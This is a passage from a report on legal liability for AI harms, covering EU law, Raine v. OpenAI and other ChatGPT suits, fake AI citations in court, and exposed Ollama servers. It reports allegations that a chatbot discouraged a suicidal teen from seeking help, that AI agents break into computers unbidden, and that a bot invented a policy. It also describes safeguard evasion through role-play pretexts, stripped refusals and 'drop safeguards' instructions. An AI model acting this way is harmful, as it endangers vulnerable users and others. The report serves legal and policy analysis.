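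The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a patient depends on older law about medical devices and professional care.

A company can also acquire a provider's duties by modifying a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. The medicine company's fine-tuning on medical texts might take 10²¹, one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so it would not become the provider of a new model.

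A test based on how much computation a change to a model uses is a sensible way to spare small firms paperwork, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the change is. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computation, so almost anyone who does it would also be exempt.

Under the Act, a clinic becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a clinic that buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank emergency patients takes on the provider's duties for that use. The original provider does not have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so a sentence in a contract can shift duties that the Act created.

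The injured woman may be able to get compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, but not under the Act. The Directive treats software as a product, so she would have to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. She could claim against the medicine company, and also against the developer if the defect was in the model. Neither could use its contract terms to exclude the claim. A court could reduce the payment if she was partly at fault, but not because a third party had also contributed to the injury.

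The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the medicine company builds a commercial chatbot on such a model, the company is liable for the model's defects as well as any it introduces. Courts may have to decide whether the exemption covers a developer like Moonshot, which gives away its model's weights but also sells access to the model.

### Raine v. OpenAI

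The United States has no comparable statute, so judges must apply ordinary injury law to chatbots. In the best-known case, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom California named its chatbot law, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over his death. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News report reposted by 1001rss, chat logs in the lawsuit showed GPT-4o discouraging him from seeking help and offering to help write a suicide note.

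The *First Amended Complaint* mainly claims strict product liability and negligence. Strict liability requires the family to show that ChatGPT was defective or lacked a proper warning, whether or not OpenAI took reasonable care. For negligence, they have to show that the company was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family's strict liability argument relies on what an ordinary customer would expect of a safe product.

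OpenAI argued in its November 2025 answer that Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It cited terms that required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards, and said that people use it at their "sole risk". Raine's parents say he got past the warnings easily, for instance by pretending he was building a character.

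The terms are a weak defence on their own. Minors can generally disown contracts in California. Under product law, a manufacturer should also plan for misuse it can foresee, and a rule against discussing self-harm is evidence that OpenAI foresaw such discussions. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said in a statement reported by Carrier Management (2025) that the company was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

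OpenAI has a better argument about causation. It says in its filing that Raine had reported suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT and had told the chatbot that people ignored his cries for help. It also says that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and trusted people. A jury could take this as proof that OpenAI warned him repeatedly, or it could conclude that the system had detected the danger each time and that the company should have designed it to stop. The full chat history is under seal, so outsiders can't judge which reading fits better.

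The company also relies on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from many lawsuits over what other people post. It is doubtful that this protection covers a chatbot's answers, because the company's own model produces them, but the question remains open.

No jury has yet heard the misuse defence. On 3 February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined Raine with other ChatGPT cases for joint handling, over the Raine family's objection, and stayed them until a judge took over. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve cases at that point. On 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco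 Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 cases on 1 December.

Many of the people in these cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight early ones. Five involved the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The parental consent rule can help OpenAI in only the two cases involving minors. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement because, it says, initial filings often leave out important circumstances.

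### Product or service?

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If Schulman agrees, the families will probably lose their strict liability claims and have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The families reply that making the chatbot emotionally intimate is a design choice like any other.

An earlier case against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, suggests a middle position. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the court in Garcia v. Character Technologies treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it. A missing age check is easy to classify under this rule. A chatbot's tendency to agree with its users is harder to classify, because it could be a defect in the design or a feature of what the chatbot expresses. The ruling came from a federal court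 in Florida, so the California judge does not have to follow it.

Courts may give the label less weight than lawyers do. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says the inquiry is moving towards warnings, default settings, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs. It adds that a company that wins on the law can still be harmed during the case, because it may have to hand over records of its internal tests and design decisions.

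State governments can partly avoid the problem by suing over a company's safety claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had done so in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming, without a good basis, that its products were safe. Their examples include dangerous medical advice. If a court finds that the company misled the public, it matters much less whether a particular user broke the terms.

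### When the victim never used the chatbot

Another obstacle for the poisoned wife's family would be that American law does not usually require a person to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. One of the best-known exceptions comes from Tarasoff, a 1976 California case in which the court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take steps to protect the intended victim.

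In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it had no such duty. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

That argument would be harder to make about the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, if the plaintiffs can prove what they allege. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI's safety team recommended referring the attacker's account to the authorities, and that public relations officials overruled it. OpenAI disputes this account. EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026) describes a November suit in which Oregon links the same shooting to weak protections for minors.

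A broad duty to report could send many innocent people's conversations to the police. If one conversation in a million came from a real attacker and a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the police would receive about 1,000 false reports for each real one. If the duty began only after trained staff had reviewed an account and found a credible threat, companies would file far fewer reports. But they might also review fewer accounts to avoid the duty, unless the law required some monitoring too.

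A provider can also learn of misuse from the victim. In April 2026 a woman told OpenAI that her former partner was using ChatGPT to stalk her. The company suspended his account, and a judge ordered it to keep the account locked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If he had been running an open-weight model at home, no company would have had an account to lock or chat logs to hand over.

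Some users are both victims and wrongdoers. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a plan for killing him. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge in another case, about two deaths, refused to wait for the California proceedings because they would not resolve every claim. Courts may therefore give different answers.

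### New statutes and prosecutions

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under this law, the medicine company could not argue that the chatbot had acted by itself. It could still argue that the woman was partly at fault or that the advice did not cause her seizure, so most of the misuse defence remains available.

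The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products, settling the argument over whether they are services. Developers would be liable for unreasonably dangerous designs and missing warnings. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to unreasonably escape liability.

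Criminal law deals mainly with the user. A poisoner is guilty of murder whether he learned the method from a chatbot or a library book. Existing laws against fraud and computer intrusion also apply to people who use AI, though legislators have filled some gaps. The US federal Take It Down Act of 2025, for instance, made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. In Japan, prosecutors used an older law against a man who had created a malicious program with the help of generative AI, and in 2024 a Tokyo court gave him a suspended prison sentence.

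Prosecution works only if the police can identify and arrest the offender. Many of the people in Anthropic's misuse reports worked from countries unlikely to extradite them, often through stolen keys or resold accounts. Using a hosted model at least leaves records that a court can demand.

### Who should bear the loss?

Companies often argue that the user chose the act. This argument is convincing in the case of the poisoner, who lied to get the information and knew what he would do with it. It is less convincing in the case of the woman with epilepsy, who chose to follow the advice but had no way to know it was wrong. It hardly applies when an AI agent breaks into a computer without its user's knowledge, another danger the eight states raise.

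Other people can share responsibility for a deliberate crime. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man shouting that he will kill his wife has also done wrong. The developer of a hosted model may be in a similar position if it has seen a user's threat. If the user downloaded the model instead, the developer has not seen the threat, and a user who also removed the model's refusals has deliberately chosen both to remove them and to commit the crime.

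A second argument is that the deployer should be responsible because it knows the setting. The medicine company knows that its users are ill and that some will want to stop their tablets, while the developer sees their questions among millions on other subjects. But the company can use this knowledge well only if the developer has told it where the model tends to fail, which is why the EU's information duties matter. The company has more responsibility if it runs an open-weight model, because it alone chooses the filters and keeps the records. The argument does not apply when a person runs a model for private use, because there is no separate deployer.

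The case for making developers pay rests on the cost of preventing harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. American judges use a related test for negligence, based on whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

Suppose 1,000 companies build chatbots on one hosted model, and each chatbot causes an average of $50,000 of harm a year. A safeguard would halve that harm. A company that built its own would spend $40,000 a year to prevent $25,000 of harm. The developer could build one for all of them for $2 million a year and prevent $25 million of harm. Under the negligence test, the developer would be careless to go without the safeguard, but no single company would be.

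The same reasoning can place responsibility on the deployer. If the medicine company could prevent $300,000 of harm by paying a pharmacist $100,000 to check answers, it should do so, because the developer has no pharmacist and does not know which answers need checking. Making either party solely responsible would leave some cheap precautions untaken.

The developer of a downloadable model can take cheap precautions only before release. It can filter the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, test whether those refusals can be removed, and decide whether to publish. A developer that skips such tests is a reasonable target for a lawsuit, particularly since people remove refusals so routinely that developers should foresee it. But if developers were liable for everything that anyone later did with the model, few could afford to publish weights, and hospitals that want to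 keep patients' records on their own computers would lose a good option.

A plaintiff would also have to show that the release made a difference. If the poisoner could have got the same answer from five other models, the developer of the sixth can argue that withholding its model would not have saved the poisoner's wife. Courts have sometimes divided the loss among several careless defendants, but they have not worked out how to do this for language models.

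A victim's family may have a good legal claim but nobody to collect from. Suppose a poisoner used a downloaded model and is now in prison with no money. No company was running the model for him, and its developer may be in a country whose courts will not enforce an American judgment. Compulsory insurance could cover such losses for commercial chatbots, as it does for cars, but an insurer needs a known policyholder, and nobody keeps a register of private copies.

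## How well do users and deployers meet their responsibilities?

A developer can tell users in its terms to check a chatbot's answers, and a law can require a clinic to have someone oversee its AI system. These rules prevent harm only if people follow them. In experiments, many people accept wrong answers even after being warned. Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, yet courts keep finding briefs that cite cases invented by a language model.

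### Warnings and lessons

Most chatbots display a short notice that they can make mistakes. For the notice to help, a user has to doubt an answer, check it, find the error and change their mind. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's advice on diagnoses.

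People may stop noticing a message that appears under every answer. They may also read it as a sign that the company is honest, and trust the answer more. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, raises both possibilities.

More specific help seems to work better. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people who learned where an AI system tended to fail caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. Links to sources also helped, because they make checking easier. But an explanation from the model made people more likely to accept its answer, right or wrong.

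People also check more when they have something to lose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could consult an AI that was usually wrong. Nearly everyone stopped admitting that they didn't know. Without a reward for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without the AI but were right only about a third as often. Some must have followed the AI on questions they could have answered correctly by themselves. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people relied on the AI less and overruled it more. Real chatbots are right much more often than this one was, so the same deference would usually do less harm.

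The evidence is mixed on whether teaching people about AI helps them use it responsibly. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a lesson in AI literacy improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. A 2025 study that it cites found that a short course did not reduce students' reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* found that American medical students who know more about AI report more careful habits, but this may be because careful students read more about AI.

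People can use a good model willingly and still get poor results. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used whatever method they normally would.

### Invented cases in court

Language models can produce citations with a plausible name, court and date for cases that never existed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and defended them after the airline's lawyers could not find them. The judge fined the two lawyers $5,000.

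These filings are a good test of whether people meet their responsibilities, because warnings and penalties should work at least as well on lawyers as on anyone else. Lawyers are trained to check sources, sign what they file, and can look up a case in minutes.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 712 decisions worldwide in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports a total of 2,203 by October 2026. A separate British list reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases that month, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

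The table gives two counts of the American entries in Charlotin's database. The first comes from Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026), and the second from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

| Year of decision | All American entries | Entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 | 668 by 27 July | 361 by 10 October |

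Most of the others involve people who represented themselves, often because they couldn't afford a lawyer. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that these people have the most to gain from AI but are the least able to spot a fake citation, because they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that a chatbot can invent a case.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases up to October 2025. Of the law firms involved, 90% had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half had only one. Small firms are common in the United States, so this doesn't prove that their lawyers are more careless, though a lawyer working alone has no colleague to catch mistakes.

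Judges and arbitrators have made the same mistake. Langham counts four American entries from the first seven months of 2026 in which a judge was responsible. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

### Have the penalties worked?

The recorded number of these decisions by American courts rose from about 1.4 a day in 2025 to 3.2 a day in the first seven months of 2026. In the law journal article *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Rodriguez (2026) concludes that the existing penalties have failed to deter lawyers.

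That is probably right, but the counts can't prove it, for the same reasons as with AI companies' counts of banned accounts. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fakes. A decision in 2026 may also concern a brief from 2025, so the effect of a penalty would take months to appear in the counts.

Wider use explains some of the growth in recorded cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That share rose by only a fifth, while recorded cases more than doubled. But each user may also rely on AI for many more briefs than before.

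The penalties are smaller than the headlines suggest. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* counted at least $145,000 in American sanctions in the first quarter of 2026 and took this as a sign that courts had lost patience, but two cases made up almost all of that sum. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 (27%) of 587 entries involving lawyers, and the median amount was $3,000.

If courts catch one in 20 lawyers who file an invented case, which is a guess, and 27% of those caught pay $3,000, the expected fine is about $40. That is much less than the value of the hours that AI saves. The estimate leaves out embarrassment, lost clients and the risk to a lawyer's licence. About a fifth of the entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Still, a lawyer in a hurry could easily decide to take the risk.

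Fines may have become less common. By Langham's figures, American courts imposed them in 19% of the cases from 2025 and 9% of those from early 2026. Some of the 2026 cases were still open, so the 9% will probably rise.

People who represent themselves in court usually get a warning. Of nine American decisions dated 30 April 2026 in an early copy of Charlotin's database, six concerned people representing themselves. Four got a warning and two had to explain themselves. Of the three lawyers, two had to explain themselves and one paid $1,500. Leniency is reasonable for a first mistake by someone who didn't know the danger, but it does little to warn the next person, who has probably never heard of the case.

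Courts punish dishonesty more severely than the original error. In two 2026 appeals that Vaquill describes, the judges wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly. A New York judge ended one lawyer's case over false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The ABA Journal reports that some courts now also fault lawyers who fail to notice the other side's fake citations.

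Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that the federal courts should publish totals of the sanctions they impose, because nobody can now tell whether larger fines deter lawyers or whether requiring them to disclose their use of AI helps. With those totals, researchers could compare courts that adopted a rule with similar courts that didn't.

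Checking every brief automatically might do more than raising fines, because a lawyer who expects the court to find a fake citation has a strong reason to find it first. Free Law Project, the nonprofit Hicks writes for, offers a free tool that compares a brief's citations with more than 18 million real ones. The tool can't check whether a real case supports the lawyer's point. Demir notes that 933 of the 2,203 matters involved a real authority that didn't support the point it was cited for, so someone still has to read the cases.

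Users still need to check the output of better models. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting tasks and found that GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one fake, if the errors were independent. Today's models may do better, but a lower error rate could make lawyers check less.

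### What a business can control

A deployer has more ways to prevent harm than a user does. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot can answer questions and change bookings.

| Control | What the agency might do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Tell it to quote refund terms only from the official page | The model ignores them, or a customer talks it out of them |
| Filters | Block answers that contain another customer's details | The details appear in a form the filter doesn't recognise |
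| Logging | Keep conversations so that staff can trace a wrong answer | Nobody reads them |
| Human review | Have an employee approve large refunds | The employee approves everything |
| Limits on an agent | Let it look up bookings but not cancel them | Someone gives it wider permissions to save time |

Some businesses have skipped the simplest of these precautions. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, and a tribunal held the airline responsible. Rodriguez describes a software company's support chatbot that told a programmer a fault was a "new policy" when no such policy existed. Either company could have caught this kind of error by testing its chatbot with questions customers were likely to ask.

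Deployers are not always good at predicting those questions. For *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 87 university educators to build and test chatbots. The educators built 214, and the researchers analysed more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half. The educators' tests did not match how other people then used the chatbots, although the training had covered how to evaluate a model's output. A small business owner with no training will probably do worse.

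A company may rely on human review for its most important decisions, but reviewers miss many errors. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made decisions with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overruled it in 30.5% of cases, but the AI was correct in about two-thirds of those. They also accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. At best, their final decisions were right 64% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the advice.

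Experts can also be misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated system that they thought was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% in the most experienced group and from 80% to 20% in the least experienced. The system gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 images, which is probably more than a hospital would tolerate. But the radiologists had first seen it get ten in a row right, much as an employee sees a good chatbot get most things right.

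A business can make human review more useful by having employees record their own answer before they see the model's, or by directing them to the answers most likely to be wrong. Demir tested an inexpensive version of the second approach on a legal task, accepting a language model's answer only when a smaller model agreed and sending the rest to a person. This halved the number of wrong citations.

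For an agent that can act by itself, technical limits are safer than instructions. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, most of the testers using agents broke the rules, which would have mattered much less if the agents had been unable to reach machines that were off limits.

### Models left open to the internet

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer takes on the deployer's responsibilities, often without a security team. The best evidence on how well they meet them comes from an internet scan that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published in January 2026.

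They looked for Ollama, a free program for running models at home or at work. By default, only the computer it runs on can reach it. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, and a stranger may then be able to use the model without a password.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries over 293 days. A little over 30% of the machines were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). The scans found 36% of the machines only once, while about 23,000 machines accounted for most of the observations. The machine count may include some home computers more than once because their internet addresses change.

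More than 48% of the machines advertised that their model could use tools, such as running code or calling other programs. This makes exposure more dangerous, since a stranger might get such a model to read the machine owner's files. Strangers can also use the machine to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity.

At least 201 machines had standard instructions telling the model to drop its safeguards. That is about 0.1% of the total, but SentinelLABS calls it a lower bound because it could see only some of the instructions. The count would also miss models retrained to remove their refusals. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a Reuters story carried by Aaj News, reports that the researchers could read the instructions of about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity.

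Most of the owners were therefore probably careless and meant no harm. The scan couldn't detect people who kept the default setting, so the study can't show how common such carelessness is. It found that many of those who opened their machines left them open for months.

SentinelLABS describes a "governance inversion", in which thousands of people each answer for their own machine while nearly all of them depend on models from a few developers. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families. Persuading 175,000 owners to change a setting is very hard, and SentinelLABS could not tell what kind of network nearly a fifth of the machines were on. Ollama could much more easily require a password whenever someone opens the program to the internet. Ollama did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

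### Is it fair to blame the user?

Critics of "responsible use" say it moves the blame to the people with the least information and power. They can find good examples in the court cases. One lawyer told a federal judge that he had trusted Lexis+ AI, a research tool from a well-known legal publisher. The judge replied that good faith was "no excuse" and fined him. Pfefferkorn argues that companies' "marketing shouldn't outgun their disclaimers", and points out that they have sold such tools as free of invented cases even though tests found many.

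A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, but a tenant fighting an eviction may not know that she needs to, and she may have turned to the chatbot because she had no other help. Parents may likewise not know about parental controls, which protect a child only if a parent switches them on.

The usual argument for holding users and deployers responsible is that only they know the context. OpenAI can't tell whether a paragraph about contract law will end up in a student's notes or a court filing, but the lawyer who signs the filing can. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Reuters that developers of open models are not responsible for every later misuse, but must anticipate foreseeable harm, document the risks and offer tools to reduce them.

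The reply is convincing when the user knows that an answer might be wrong and can check it at a reasonable cost. That is true of a lawyer with a citation to look up. It is often untrue of the tenant, and of a patient whose chatbot explains a blood test. A developer that wants such people to take more responsibility would have to give them several things:

- **Error rates for particular tasks**, in plain language. "This model invents about one legal citation in 15" is more useful than "this model can make mistakes".
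- **Warnings where errors are likely**, such as beside a dose or a citation.
- **Links to the sources** behind an answer, so that checking takes seconds.
- **Safe default settings**, so that a beginner has to make a deliberate choice to remove a protection.
- **Notice of changes to a model**, so that a business can repeat its tests before its customers find the new faults.

Developers could do all of these things, though they cost money and some would make the product look worse. A company that advertised its error rate might lose customers to a competitor that didn't, so a rule for all companies would probably work better than leaving each one to decide.

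With a link, the tenant can find out that a case exists, but because she isn't a lawyer, she may be unable to tell whether it helps her. Still, Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that plaintiffs and small firms have used AI to win cases, including one with a $27.5 million verdict. Telling the tenant not to use a chatbot would leave her with no help, so a court that wants fewer invented cases might do better to run her filing through a citation checker and give her a chance to correct it.
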